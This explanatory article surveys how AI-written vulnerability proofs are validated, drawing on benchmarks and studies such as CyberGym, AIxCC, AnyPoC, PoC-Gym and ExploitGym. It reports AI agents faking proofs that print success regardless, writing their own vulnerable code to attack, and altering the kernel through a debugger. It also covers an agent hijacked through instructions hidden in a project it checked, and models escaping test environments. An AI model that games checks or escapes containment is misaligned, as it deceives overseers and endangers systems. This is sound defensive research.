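In June 2025 the best combinations of agent and model solved about 20% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. GLM-5.3 scored 85.3% in the run that Ding and Wu examined, or 78.8% counting only inputs that trigger the intended flaw.

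Small differences between the top CyberGym scores mean little. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks, such as a description of one flaw paired with a recorded crash caused by another. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym from its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, "due to saturation". CyberGym's successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 tasks by depthfirst's count, which require an agent to discover a flaw, prove it and patch it.

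### When nobody has fixed the flaw

CyberGym can compare each program with a patched build because the flaws in its dataset were fixed months or years ago. When an agent reports a new flaw, no patched build exists. The validator could apply a fix the agent proposes, but the comparison would be only as good as that fix, which might just disable the affected feature.

Tests of discovery therefore usually accept any suitable crash, even one in an unexpected place. Anthropic runs one such test on about 830 entry points from 228 OSS-Fuzz projects. The model receives a fully patched build and no hint about where to look. Claude Mythos 5.1 produced at least a memory-safety crash in 78.7% of trials, about the same as the two earlier models in the comparison. Wang and colleagues found 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities among CyberGym inputs that had triggered something other than the intended flaw.

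A new flaw does come with a clean version for comparison if a recent change to the code introduced it. The version from before the change should run without failing on the input that triggers the flaw. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used this comparison in its AI Cyber Challenge.

### Scoring proofs in the AI Cyber Challenge

The challenge ran for two years and ended with a final in August 2025. Each team built a system that had to work without human help, finding and patching flaws in real open-source software to which the organisers had added flaws. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a system scored for finding a flaw only if it submitted a proof of vulnerability that worked through a given harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to the code. In "delta mode" tasks, the system received a code change and had to find a flaw that appeared only after the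 change. The faulty line could be older than the change, which might only switch on the feature containing it.

A proof earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, according to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), one finalist's account of its system. A system could also earn a point by correctly judging a bug report that the organisers supplied, and another by matching up its submissions about the same flaw. All these values fell steadily to half by the deadline. The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by a factor that depended on accuracy:

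challenge score = AM × (points for proofs, patches, judgments and matches)

*SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, gives the penalty at several levels of accuracy. The loss was negligible when 90% of submissions were accurate, 6% when half were, and 13% when 40% were. These figures match the formula AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where *r* is the share of accurate submissions. By the same formula, a system with curl's 2025 rate of genuine reports, one in twenty, would lose 81% of its points.

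The scoring allowed a fair amount of guessing but penalised large numbers of bad submissions. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, lists wrong patches and wrong judgments of bug reports among the submissions that lowered the score. These were harder to check than proofs. A crash is enough to confirm a proof, whereas the organisers reviewed the patches by hand after the competition.

*Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from the US health research agency ARPA-H, reports that the teams found 54 of the added flaws and patched 43. The success rates depend on which total is used. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the results ceremony, lists 70 added flaws, which gives 77% found and 61% patched. DARPA's later figures, 86% and 68%, match a total of 63.

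The teams also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. They patched 11 of these, all in Java programs, but had no proof of vulnerability for three of the 11. A system can evidently repair some flaws that it has not managed to trigger, so strictly requiring proof would discard such findings.

### Assertions for flaws that do not crash

Some of the worst flaws break none of the general rules that sanitizers check. *SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and often controls money or other property. The contract manages digital collectibles, and its `mint` function makes any caller the owner of any item. A thief can use the function to take the whole collection, but no sanitizer would report it because it runs without error.

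An oracle for this flaw needs an assertion about ownership. In simplified form, a test for item number 7 could look like this:

```
before = ownerOf(7)
mint(7)                  // the attacker makes this call
after = ownerOf(7)
assert(before != attacker && after == attacker)
```

Here the assertion holds if the attack succeeds. Nearly every flaw needs a different assertion, and writing them by hand is slow. SmartPoC uses a language model to write them.

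The system starts from a finding by a human auditor or an analysis tool. It collects the functions named in the finding and others an attack might need, such as the deposit function an attacker must call before withdrawing. The model then writes a test that carries out the attack. If the test fails to compile or run, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five attempts in total. Once the test runs, the model picks a value from the contract's public functions and adds code to read it before and after the attack. If the value changes, a language model judges whether the change fits the reported flaw.

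Chen and colleagues tested SmartPoC on two benchmarks with 567 labelled flaws in total. It confirmed about 85% of the flaws, and experts judged 98.3% of its confirmed findings valid on one benchmark and 98.7% on the other. Comparing values before and after the attack helped, since only 88% and 93% of the tests that merely ran without error were valid.

The 98% precision is less impressive than it sounds because nearly every case in these benchmarks contained a real flaw. When *p* is close to 1 in the precision formula, even a careless validator gets high precision. In a harder test, experts repaired 239 of the contracts but kept the original descriptions of the flaws. SmartPoC wrongly confirmed two of the repaired flaws, so *f* was a little under 1%.

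The results were worse when SmartPoC checked raw findings from six analysis tools, which is closer to how people would use it. In the samples that experts reviewed, precision was 76% and 80% on the two benchmarks and 75% on a set of 114 recently published Ethereum projects. SmartPoC confirmed 236 of the 545 findings from those projects, at an average cost of $0.03 per finding. A rough estimate from the reviewed samples is that about a third of the 545 were real and that SmartPoC accepted roughly 16% of the false ones, which is many times the rate on the repaired contracts.

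The difference probably comes from how specific the claims were. The description of a repaired flaw still specifies exactly which attack to try, and the attack fails. With a vague warning, the model must work out what the flaw would be and what would count as proof. For the tool with the shortest warnings, 14 of the 20 false accepts that the researchers examined came from the model misreading the warning.

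The assertion itself can be wrong. Suppose a tool reports only "unsafe withdrawal". The model might write a test in which the attacker deposits money, withdraws it and ends up with a higher balance than just before the withdrawal. That assertion would also hold for any honest customer, and running the test again would give the same result. Antiproof's reviewed oracles avoid this problem, but SmartPoC creates a new oracle for each finding, and no person reviews it.

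Chen and colleagues also saw the model write a vulnerable version of the contract's function and use it in the test in place of the real one. The test then passed whether or not the real contract had the flaw. SmartPoC deletes such replacements before it runs anything.

### Finding bugs in Firefox

Firefox is unusually well suited to using crashes as proof. Much of the browser is C++ code that handles untrusted web pages. Its developer, Mozilla, already had large systems for fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to provoke crashes. Mozilla also treats most memory errors as security problems without requiring an exploit.

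In early 2026 Anthropic set Claude Opus 4.6 to look for new flaws in the current version of Firefox. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, write that after twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has released. One researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, and two colleagues then did too. By the time the researchers had filed the report, the model had produced fifty more distinct inputs that crashed the browser.

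People could not keep up at that rate. Mozilla suggested that Anthropic send all the crashes in bulk without validating each one, even when nobody was sure that it mattered for security. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent 112 reports. Mozilla's engineers said that minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches made the reports trustworthy. A minimal test case contains little beyond what is needed to trigger the crash, so an engineer can run it quickly and has less to read when looking for the cause.

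Of the 112 reports, 22 became CVEs, and Mozilla rated 14 of those high severity. Many of the other 90 were probably ordinary bugs rather than false reports, since Mozilla fixed most of the reported issues in Firefox 148, but neither organisation has published a breakdown. OSS-Scanner's reports to curl were a similar mix.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the harness that Mozilla then built on top of its fuzzing systems. Earlier experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, had produced too many false positives to be practical. In the new harness, the model could write and run test cases, and so discard guesses that its tests did not confirm. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each on one file. In the central instruction, Mozilla did little more than tell the model that this part of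 the code contained a bug and ask it to find the bug and build a test case.

Mozilla started with Opus 4.6 and later switched to Claude Mythos Preview, with which it found 271 of the security bugs that it fixed in Firefox 150. The published numbers for Firefox are easy to confuse because they cover different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 112 | Anthropic's reports, whether or not they concerned security |
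| 22 | CVEs that resulted from those reports |
| 271 | Security bugs found with Claude Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150 |
| 316 | All bugs in the three CVE entries that Mozilla used for its internal finds in Firefox 150 |
| 423 | All security bugs fixed in Firefox releases in April 2026, including 41 that outsiders reported |

The 271 are individual bugs, not CVEs, so they can't be compared directly with the 22. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low; the low rating includes crashes that don't harm the user. Mozilla rates errors such as a use-after-free as high based on AddressSanitizer's report, and assumes that an attacker could exploit any of them with enough effort. This saves the work of writing exploits and avoids dismissing a dangerous bug by mistake, but it also means that a high rating describes a kind of crash and doesn't show that an exploit works.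 Mozilla notes that one such bug is usually not enough to take over the browser.

The harness also had to reflect what an attacker might already control. Firefox handles web pages in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, and some of the most valuable bugs let an attacker escape from it. To search for these bugs, Mozilla let the model change Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code ran only inside the sandbox. The changes simulated an attacker who had already taken over that process. Without the restriction, the model could have put a bug into the privileged part of the browser and then reported it.

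A crash was not always enough to support a claim. In one report from the sample Mozilla published, a sandboxed process could make the privileged process decode any image as wallpaper. This would help an attacker only if an image decoder also had a flaw, which the report treats as hypothetical. Somebody had to reason about which process should trust which data, and Mozilla describes this kind of reasoning as difficult to automate.

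People still did much of the work. They helped choose which files to search, removed duplicates, assessed the reports, and wrote, reviewed and tested fixes. More than 100 people contributed code. The project's developers considered all 271 bugs worth fixing, but Mozilla has not published how many of the harness's reports its engineers rejected, so the harness's precision is unknown.

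## Why must the proof be run again, away from the agent that wrote it?

Anthropic's researchers reproduced Claude's first Firefox crash on a separate machine before they reported it. Many validators automate this precaution with a *replay*, which runs the proof again in a fresh, isolated environment that the agent does not control.

The agent has usually run the proof already, but it may have changed the target while working on it, so the proof needs a second run elsewhere. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, asked agents to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel and gave them the debugger GDB to inspect the kernel as it ran. In four cases the agents used GDB to alter the kernel's memory or call its functions directly, and the kernel crashed. The crashes and logs were genuine, but the debugger had caused the crashes, so the researchers counted all four cases as failures.

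### Replay step by step

DeepBinary, a benchmark in which agents look for flaws in parts of Windows without seeing the source code, has one of the more careful procedures for rerunning an agent's proof. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, require the agent to submit a small program that triggers the flaw, separate scripts to build and run it, and a written explanation.

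The validator first copies only the proof, not the agent's own account of the run. DeepBinary rebuilds the program from its source. The agent also saves a call stack, the list of functions active at the crash, but this can only support a crash that the validator has reproduced. Copying only the proof guards against invented logs, such as the debugger session in the curl report on HTTP/3. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* that reviewing saved evidence can show that it fits the flaw but "cannot rule out fabricated evidence". Their system, TAILOR, therefore replays proofs of known flaws, although its final rule still allows a proof to pass on the saved evidence alone.

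Next, the validator starts a clean environment. An agent may have created an account, loosened a setting or partly broken the program in an earlier attempt, and its proof may work only because of that leftover state. DeepBinary starts new virtual machines from an untouched copy of Windows and runs the proof as an ordinary user. In Antiproof, Shakevsky and colleagues also protect the target while the agent is still working. They give the agent a read-only copy of the source code and empty its working folder between candidates.

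The validator must also use fixed software versions and settings. Otherwise a proof could pass because the test machine runs an old release or has a protection switched off. DeepBinary accepts only proofs that work on a default installation, without changes to the Windows Registry. Version labels such as "latest" often cause mistakes because they can later point to different software. When TAILOR saves a public container image, it records a fingerprint of the exact contents instead of a label.

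Then the validator runs the proof and records the result from outside. A time limit keeps a proof that hangs from blocking the queue. In DeepBinary the limit is 180 seconds, and a debugger on a second virtual machine records the crash. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a weaker arrangement, in which a language model writes both the test container's set-up and the test script, and the container itself prints a verdict such as "CONFIRMED". The container is well isolated, but a script that printed "CONFIRMED" without testing anything could pass.

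The recorded result has to match a signal stated beforehand. Otherwise, a validator could accept any alarming output. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, wrote down the expected effects of 102 known flaws before running another team's proofs of them. One proof printed its success message every time, without checking whether the claimed effect had occurred. A canary, or planted secret, can also serve as the signal. In *Aftershock* (2026), agents turn known Linux flaws into attacks on Android and submit each one as an app. An evaluator that uses no language model then puts a fresh secret in a protected file, installs the app and launches it. The secret did not exist while the agent was working, so the agent cannot have saved it earlier.

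Finally, the validator destroys the environment. If one proof writes a file to a forbidden place and the file stays there, the next proof may appear to succeed too.

### Failures that are not evidence against a finding

Good proofs can also fail in a clean environment. In a pilot, Chen ran ten proofs that their makers listed as successes, and only three produced the expected kind of signal on a clean copy. Most of the failures came from outdated package sources, compilation errors or defects in the published files. Three more of the pilot's 20 cases worked after Chen changed one to three lines in the build files, without changing the attack. Ten proofs from a single benchmark are a small sample, but proofs written by people have similar problems. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), participants tried to reproduce 150 catalogued flaws from public reports, and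 only 42 worked directly. One report supplied the malicious input but left out the steps needed to deliver it.

A validator should therefore treat a failed build differently from a proof that ran and had no effect. *OpenAnt* reports the two separately and returns build errors to the model for up to three rounds of correction. Under Chen's rule, which seems right, such repairs may change the environment if necessary, but not the attack or the expected signal.

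Proofs are harder to rerun for web applications, because the flaw may depend on what users did earlier. For example, showing that one customer can open another's invoice requires two customers and an invoice. These don't exist on a clean machine, so a script that sends only the final request fails. For such cases, He and colleagues have a second agent reconstruct the steps from the saved evidence and carry them out. This confirms some real findings that would otherwise be rejected, but a language model then decides what to replay. A proof that creates its own users and invoice would avoid this problem.

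### Races and repeated runs

Some real flaws appear only when two events happen in the right order within a tiny interval. One of these race conditions, CVE-2021-30465, affected runc, a program that starts containers. Runc checked that a folder was safe and then attached storage to it by name. Between those two steps, an attacker could replace the folder with a link and make the host machine's files appear inside the container.

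*Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) found that this gap typically lasted no more than 28 microseconds. The attack worked in 603 of 2,000 runs, or about 30%. A validator that ran the proof once would reject this real flaw about 70% of the time.

Repetition helps. If each run succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

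The runc flaw has a 76% chance of appearing at least once in four runs and a 96% chance in nine. A flaw that appears in 1% of runs needs 299 runs to reach a 95% chance. Naeem and Henry cite a race that succeeded less than once in a million attempts on one system.

Repetition also gives false findings more chances. Suppose that a false finding produces the expected signal by accident in 2% of runs, perhaps because a slow server resembles a successful timing attack. The acceptance rule then matters a great deal:

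| Successes required | Chance of accepting the runc flaw (30% per run) | Chance of accepting the false finding (2% per run) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 1 of 4 | 76% | 8% |
| 2 of 4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| 1 of 12 | 99% | 22% |
| 3 of 12 | 75% | 0.15% |

Requiring three successes in twelve runs accepts the real flaw about as often as requiring one success in four, but accepts the false one only about one-fiftieth as often. It also takes three times as many runs. With a canary, accidental success is so unlikely that one success is enough, however many runs it takes.

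DeepBinary accepts a single crash in four runs. That is reasonable for an operating system kernel, which rarely crashes by accident. A language model then checks whether the crash fits the agent's explanation. For most targets, two of the four runs use Driver Verifier, a Windows tool that makes drivers crash as soon as they misuse memory. The other two runs don't use it because it changes memory layout and timing and can hide some crashes. The 90% success rate that Google rewards in kernelCTF would be a poor test of whether a flaw exists, since the runc attack would fail it.

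A validator can sometimes remove the luck. Naeem and Henry's tool, Chronos, pauses runc just before it uses the folder, lets a separate process make the swap, and then lets runc continue. The attack then succeeded in all 100 runs. The swap uses only the permissions an attacker would have, so a success shows that the flaw exists. It does not show how often a real attacker would win the race, because real attackers cannot pause runc.

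A vulnerable program can also look fixed when the exploit loses a race. In 800 trials on the vulnerable version of runc, the swap did not take effect in time. Two simpler checkers that used only the outcome labelled the program fixed in all 800. Chronos never labelled it fixed, because it has a third verdict, "indeterminate", for runs without enough evidence to decide. Validators for new findings could use the same verdict when a race never took place.

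Flaws like these may take many attempts to confirm. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a race condition in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for more than four years. A fuzzer eventually produced a crash, but no input that reliably reproduced it. An agent guessed the cause and wrote a proof, which failed many times over several hours before it confirmed the guess. A validator that stopped at the first failure would have rejected the flaw, which now has a CVE number.

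### AnyPoC's analyser, generator and checker

DeepBinary and Chronos each cover a narrow range of flaws. AnyPoC, released in April 2026, is meant for almost any bug in almost any program. Its three language model agents are designed to take a written bug report, from a person or a model, and return either an executable proof or a rejection (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, *ANYPoC*, 2026).

The *analyser* compares the report with the source code and rejects it if the facts are wrong. One report claimed that Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly code, broke the rules of the Rust language by copying zero bytes from a null pointer. The analyser found the copying operation and compared two versions of Rust's documentation, which showed that the rule had changed, so it rejected the report. This takes much less work than writing a proof, but the result is an untested judgment by a model.

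The *generator* writes a proof, runs it and debugs it until it seems to trigger the bug. The generator then gets a second prompt to rerun the finished proof and save the logs. Zhao and colleagues added this step because the generator sometimes stopped without running its proof properly. The generator can give up at any point, which ends work on the report. It can also consult notes from earlier attempts on how to build and test each project. In a separate trial on 96 true reports, these notes raised the number of valid proofs from 56 to 65.

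The *checker* reads the report, the proof and the saved logs and states what signal should appear if the bug is real. It then copies the proof into a fresh workspace, runs it and looks for that signal in the new output. According to one report, a program converted a 64-bit number to 32 bits and could corrupt it. The checker expected an error from a sanitizer that detects undefined behaviour. It ran the proof under several settings, saw no such error and rejected the proof. The checker also rejects proofs that depend on a set-up no real user or attacker would have.

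Zhao and colleagues withhold the generator's reasoning from the checker so that the reasoning does not bias the verdict. If the generator based its argument on a wrong early assumption, a checker that reads the argument may adopt the same assumption. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* that even the report can bias a language model that judges it.

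AnyPoC's separation is incomplete because its checker chooses the expected signal after reading the generator's logs. A misleading log could lead it to choose the wrong test. DeepBinary's judging model sees the agent's explanation and the replay records, but not the proof's source code or the agent's working log. Separation is also weaker if the workspace is only a new folder in the same container, because any change the generator made to the installed program will still be there during the check.

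### Results on 192 reports

To test AnyPoC, Zhao and colleagues collected 96 true and 96 false bug reports on seven large programs, including Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. Half of each group came from a language model and half from people. They ran AnyPoC with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and compared it with the same agents working alone. Every agent could supply a proof or declare one impossible, and the researchers judged the proofs by hand.

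| System | True reports: valid proof | True reports: invalid proof | True reports: rejected | False reports: rejected | False reports: accepted | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 43 | 51 | 2 | 4 | 92 | $2.42 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 | 6 | 28 | 82 | 14 | $5.02 |
| Codex alone | 47 | 40 | 9 | 14 | 82 | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 | 2 | 33 | 92 | 4 | $2.61 |

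Working alone, Claude Code rejected 4% of the false reports and Codex rejected 15%. The AnyPoC versions rejected 85% and 96%. On their own, the agents almost always presented something as a proof, whether or not there was a bug. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which are now old, and newer ones may give up more readily.

AnyPoC costs about twice as much per report as the plain agents and rejects many more true reports, 29% with Claude Code and 34% with Codex. It still delivers more valid proofs, because about half of the proofs the plain agents wrote for true reports were invalid. Spending the extra money on a second run of plain Claude Code brought its cost to $4.67 per report and produced valid proofs for 56 of the true reports, compared with AnyPoC's 62. It also left people with 366 proofs to inspect instead of 82.

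Most of the improvement came before the replay. The two AnyPoC versions together rejected 174 false reports, of which the analysers rejected 125, the generators 36 and the checkers 13. The checkers caught 13 of the 31 false reports that reached them (42%) and missed the other 18. Those 31 were presumably the most convincing, since two earlier agents had let them through. Still, the replay in AnyPoC is a much weaker check than a canary or a reviewed oracle, because a language model decides both what to look for and whether it appeared.

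The choice of false reports also favours AnyPoC. Zhao and colleagues drew the 48 model-made ones at random from reports that AnyPoC had rejected, then confirmed by hand that they were false, so the sample excludes any false report that AnyPoC had accepted. The 48 true model-made reports may have a similar bias, since the researchers would probably not have known about a true report that AnyPoC had rejected. The 48 false reports from people are a fairer test, and the Claude version accepted 8 of them and the Codex version 1.

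### What the field result implies about precision

Outside the test, AnyPoC processed roughly 2,700 model-written bug reports on 12 programs, which uncovered 121 new bugs. Developers had confirmed 108 and fixed 92 by publication, and 46 of the proofs became official regression tests, which projects run to make sure a bug does not return. Three of the researchers did all the manual sorting. The bugs range from wrong results to security flaws, and two received CVE numbers.

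This is a strong result, but Zhao and colleagues do not say how many reports AnyPoC accepted in the field, so its precision there is unknown. The precision formula can give a rough estimate. The 121 bugs are about 4.5% of the 2,700 reports, and this share can stand in for *p*. For *r*, the Claude version accepted 38 of 48 true model-made reports and the Codex version accepted 35 of 48, counting only valid proofs. For *f*, the Claude version accepted 8 of 48 false human-made reports and the Codex version accepted 1 of 48.

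| AnyPoC version | True reports accepted (of 121) | False reports accepted (of 2,579) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Claude Code | 96 | 430 | 18% |
| With Codex | 88 | 54 | 62% |

The Claude version finds slightly more bugs, but people would have to read about 530 proofs to find them, compared with about 140 for the Codex version. Claude Code alone would do far worse. At the rates measured in testing, it would hand over about 2,500 proofs, and about 65 of them would be valid proofs of real bugs.

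These estimates take *r* from model-made reports and *f* from human-made ones, although all the false reports in the field came from a model. Using the acceptance rates on false model-made reports instead would give a precision of 23% for the Claude version and 35% for the Codex version, but those rates come from the sample that AnyPoC had already filtered. The 62% estimate also assumes the Codex version's observed rate of one false report accepted out of 48 human-made ones. If it had accepted two, the estimate would be 45%. The true share of real reports may also be above 4.5%, because AnyPoC missed some bugs and several reports could describe the same bug.

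### Containing the validator

A validator runs attack code on purpose, so it needs protection. The proof may damage the machine it runs on or attack others on the same network. The target can be dangerous too. AI Now, a research institute, showed that instructions hidden in an untrusted software project could make an AI agent checking the project run an attacker's code on the user's machine. In another 2026 incident, which He and colleagues mention, OpenAI models escaped from their test environments and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

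The usual precaution is to run everything on a disposable machine that holds no passwords and has little access to anything else. *OpenAnt* runs its tests in a container with a read-only file system, one processor and 512 megabytes of memory. DeepBinary's virtual machines have no connection to outside networks. The agent's container in *Aftershock* has no network connection, which also keeps the agent from copying a published exploit.

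Agents often have good reason to use the internet, however. Zhao and colleagues left AnyPoC's agents connected because some bugs required documentation or extra software. Two of the researchers then read the agents' logs to see whether any had looked up an existing proof. They found no such case, but acknowledged that a complicated script could hide one. A replay is easier to isolate than the work that precedes it, because the validator can install the necessary software and then disconnect the machine before running the proof.

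AI Now recommends against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code, which would rule out almost all the agents that write executable proofs. A disposable machine removes much of the danger to the user, but text hidden in the target could still mislead a language model that reads the output and decides whether the proof worked, as AnyPoC's checker does. Such text does not affect a small program that compares a secret or looks for a crash, provided that the program runs outside the container and treats the container's output as untrusted data.

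## Does a proof that runs show the bug that was claimed?

Rerunning a proof in a clean environment can confirm that it produces the expected output, but that output may have nothing to do with the reported flaw. Suppose an agent claims that a library unpacks archives unsafely, so a malicious archive can write files anywhere on the disk. The agent's proof could write such a file itself and print "vulnerable". It would then print the same result every time the validator ran it, on any machine.

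Accepting a finding therefore means answering four separate questions:

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | A proof that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Did the proof run? | Exit status and output during a replay | A script that does not compile |
| Did it reach the target's own code? | A record of which lines ran | A script that attacks its own copy of a function |
| Did it trigger the claimed flaw? | A patched build, or a reviewer who reads the attack | An attack through a different flaw |
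| Does the flaw matter under the threat model? | The project's security policy | A crash that only an administrator can cause |

A program can easily check whether a proof ran. The questions further down the table require more knowledge of the target, and only the people responsible for a project can decide what its threat model covers.

### PoC-Gym's proofs for 20 Java vulnerabilities

Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit*, measured how often proofs pass an automatic check without reaching the flaw. They built PoC-Gym, a system in which language models write proofs for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects.

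Each model received the project's source code, a description of the flaw and a concrete goal, such as getting the target to create a file called `/tmp/command-injected`. PoC-Gym ran the model's proof on the vulnerable version of the project. The proof passed if it exited without an error and printed `[VULN]`, but the proof's own code controlled when it printed that. After a failure, the model could read the output and try again, up to ten rounds.

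In most runs, the proof also had to reach the end of one route by which an attacker's input might travel to a dangerous operation. CodeQL, a tool that analyses source code without running it, listed the possible routes, and a language model chose up to five per project. A logging tool recorded which lines of the project ran, so a proof could not pass just by printing a message.

Gezgin and colleagues then reran every proof that had passed and compared the log with the location of the real flaw, which they knew from a public benchmark.

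| Setting | Runs | Passed the runtime check | Also reached the known vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required route | 60 | 52 (86.7%) | 22 (36.7%) |
| Required route | 278 | 64 (23.0%) | 43 (15.5%) |
| Total | 338 | 116 (34.3%) | 65 (19.2%) |

Without a required route, 30 of the 52 passing proofs missed the vulnerable code, compared with 21 of 64 with one. The requirement removed bad proofs, but it did not help the models reach the real flaw in more cases. Of the 60 pairings of three models with 20 projects, 22 produced at least one proof that reached the flaw without a required route and 21 did with one, even though the models usually got five runs per project with routes and only one without.

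The route a proof is required to take through the code can also be the wrong one. In Hutool, a collection of Java utilities, the flaw was in how archives are unpacked, but the chosen route ran through code that lists the contents of program files. A proof could follow that entire route without showing the flaw.

Twenty vulnerabilities are a small sample. The three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b) all date from 2025, and newer models may well write better proofs. But the runtime check is weak whichever model is used, because any program can print `[VULN]`.

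### How the proofs missed

Gezgin and colleagues read the 51 proofs that had passed the runtime check but missed the vulnerable code. Some failures came from a vague description of the flaw or a badly chosen route, and the others came from mistakes the models made while writing the proofs.

Some proofs *hard-coded* the result. Apache Dubbo, a framework for connecting programs over a network, had a flaw that let attackers inject code. One proof meant to show this flaw supplied its own script engine, named "FakeJS", which carried out the supposed attack without using Dubbo's own scripting or routing code.

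Other proofs simulated the vulnerability. The archive library plexus-archiver did not check file names properly, so an archive containing a name that starts with `../` could write outside the intended folder. One model wrote its own method for unpacking archives, left out the same check, and attacked its own code. Another proof for this flaw created a file called `exploited_marker.txt` and then reported a vulnerability because the file existed.

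In cases of *bad validation*, the proof attacks the real target but reports success whatever happens. One of the Dubbo proofs worked like this, in simplified form:

```
try:
    attack()
    if exists(test_file):
        print("[VULN] injection worked")
        return
except Error:
    print("attack failed")

print("[VULN] reached the vulnerable code")
```

Checking for the file is a sensible test, but the program prints the success marker on its last line even if the file is missing or the attack fails with an error.

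A proof can also pass because of *harmless normal use*. The library plexus-utils, which Java programs use to run other programs, mishandled quotation marks in a way that let attackers inject commands. The proof asked the library, in the ordinary way, to run `touch`, a program that creates an empty file. The file appeared because the library ran the command it was given, so the proof did not show that an attacker could inject one.

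The last type is *blind trial*. For a flaw in Apache UIMA, a framework for analysing text, one proof listed the methods whose names contained words such as "unpack" or "extract" and called them with different combinations of arguments. Random testing does find real bugs, but a success message from a proof like this doesn't show which call worked, or why.

Running the same proofs on a patched version would have exposed many of these failures. The simulated archive attack, for instance, still works after the maintainers fix the library. PoC-Gym's data includes a patched version of every project, but its acceptance rule uses only the vulnerable version.

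### Reaching the vulnerable code without exploiting it

Even the 65 proofs that reached the known vulnerable code may not all be exploits, because the later check only required part of the vulnerable method to run. FaultLine, an older system, shows how large the difference between running vulnerable code and exploiting it can be.

*FaultLine* (Nitin, Ray and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) describes a language model agent that traces an attacker's input through a program, lists the conditions the input must satisfy, and then writes a test. One target was cron-utils, a Java library that checks schedules for recurring tasks. If a schedule is invalid, the vulnerable version copies the user's text into an error message, then treats the message as a template that may contain code. The text only reaches this step if it has the right number of fields separated by spaces. A general coding agent put its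 malicious code in a text with only two fields, so the attack failed. The FaultLine agent filled five fields with asterisks and added a command containing one space, which split the command into the sixth and seventh fields.

Nitin and colleagues point out that a much weaker test would look almost as good. It could send text containing the harmless letters "abcd" and check whether the error message repeats them. The test would run the vulnerable method, and its result would change once the maintainers fixed the flaw, so it would pass even a comparison with a patched build. But it would not show that an attacker can inject code, which is the claim, because the test injects none.

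FaultLine's final tests were checked by hand, with a separate criterion for each type of flaw. A code injection test, for example, counted as correct only if the embedded code ran. Across 100 known vulnerabilities, the tests for 31 projects reached a function that the later fix changed, but only 16 of the tests were correct.

The February 2026 version of the PoC-Gym paper suggests a similar proportion. Manual inspection found 71.5% of the proofs invalid, which corresponds to 83 of the 116 that passed. If the other 33 were all among the 65 that reached the vulnerable code, about half of those 65 were real exploits. The revised version describes manual inspection only of the proofs that did not reach the vulnerable code.

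A stricter automatic rule could reject proofs of real flaws. Nitin and colleagues considered requiring a command-injection test to run a specific program, much as a canary requires an attacker to fetch a specific secret. They decided against it because some flaws let an attacker run only certain commands. One vulnerability from 2014 allowed only the shutdown command.

Gezgin and colleagues also reran FaultLine's published proofs for the 14 vulnerabilities that both studies covered. Five worked, four did not build, four ran without reaching the flaw, and one gave the result that should have meant the flaw was absent. Nitin and colleagues had not replied to a request to confirm these results. FaultLine had reported success on only 15 of 70 Java projects, so 5 of 14 does not contradict it. In its best result, PoC-Gym succeeded on eight of the same 14, using a newer model and several runs per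 project.

### When the attack is real but uses another flaw

The agents in *ExploitGym*, released in May 2026, carry out real attacks, but often through a flaw other than the one in the task.

The benchmark contains 898 vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and in the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, the agent receives an input that triggers it and must turn that input into an attack that runs code without permission. The attack succeeds if it reaches a freshly generated flag that is inaccessible without such an attack. Language model judges then read the record of the attempt and decide whether the attack used the intended flaw.

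| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |

The researchers read some of the records to find out why agents switched. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one while studying it, such as code with weaker input checks. Less often, the agent concluded that nobody could exploit the assigned flaw under the given conditions, and searched the rest of the program for another way in. A few agents ran their own fuzzing.

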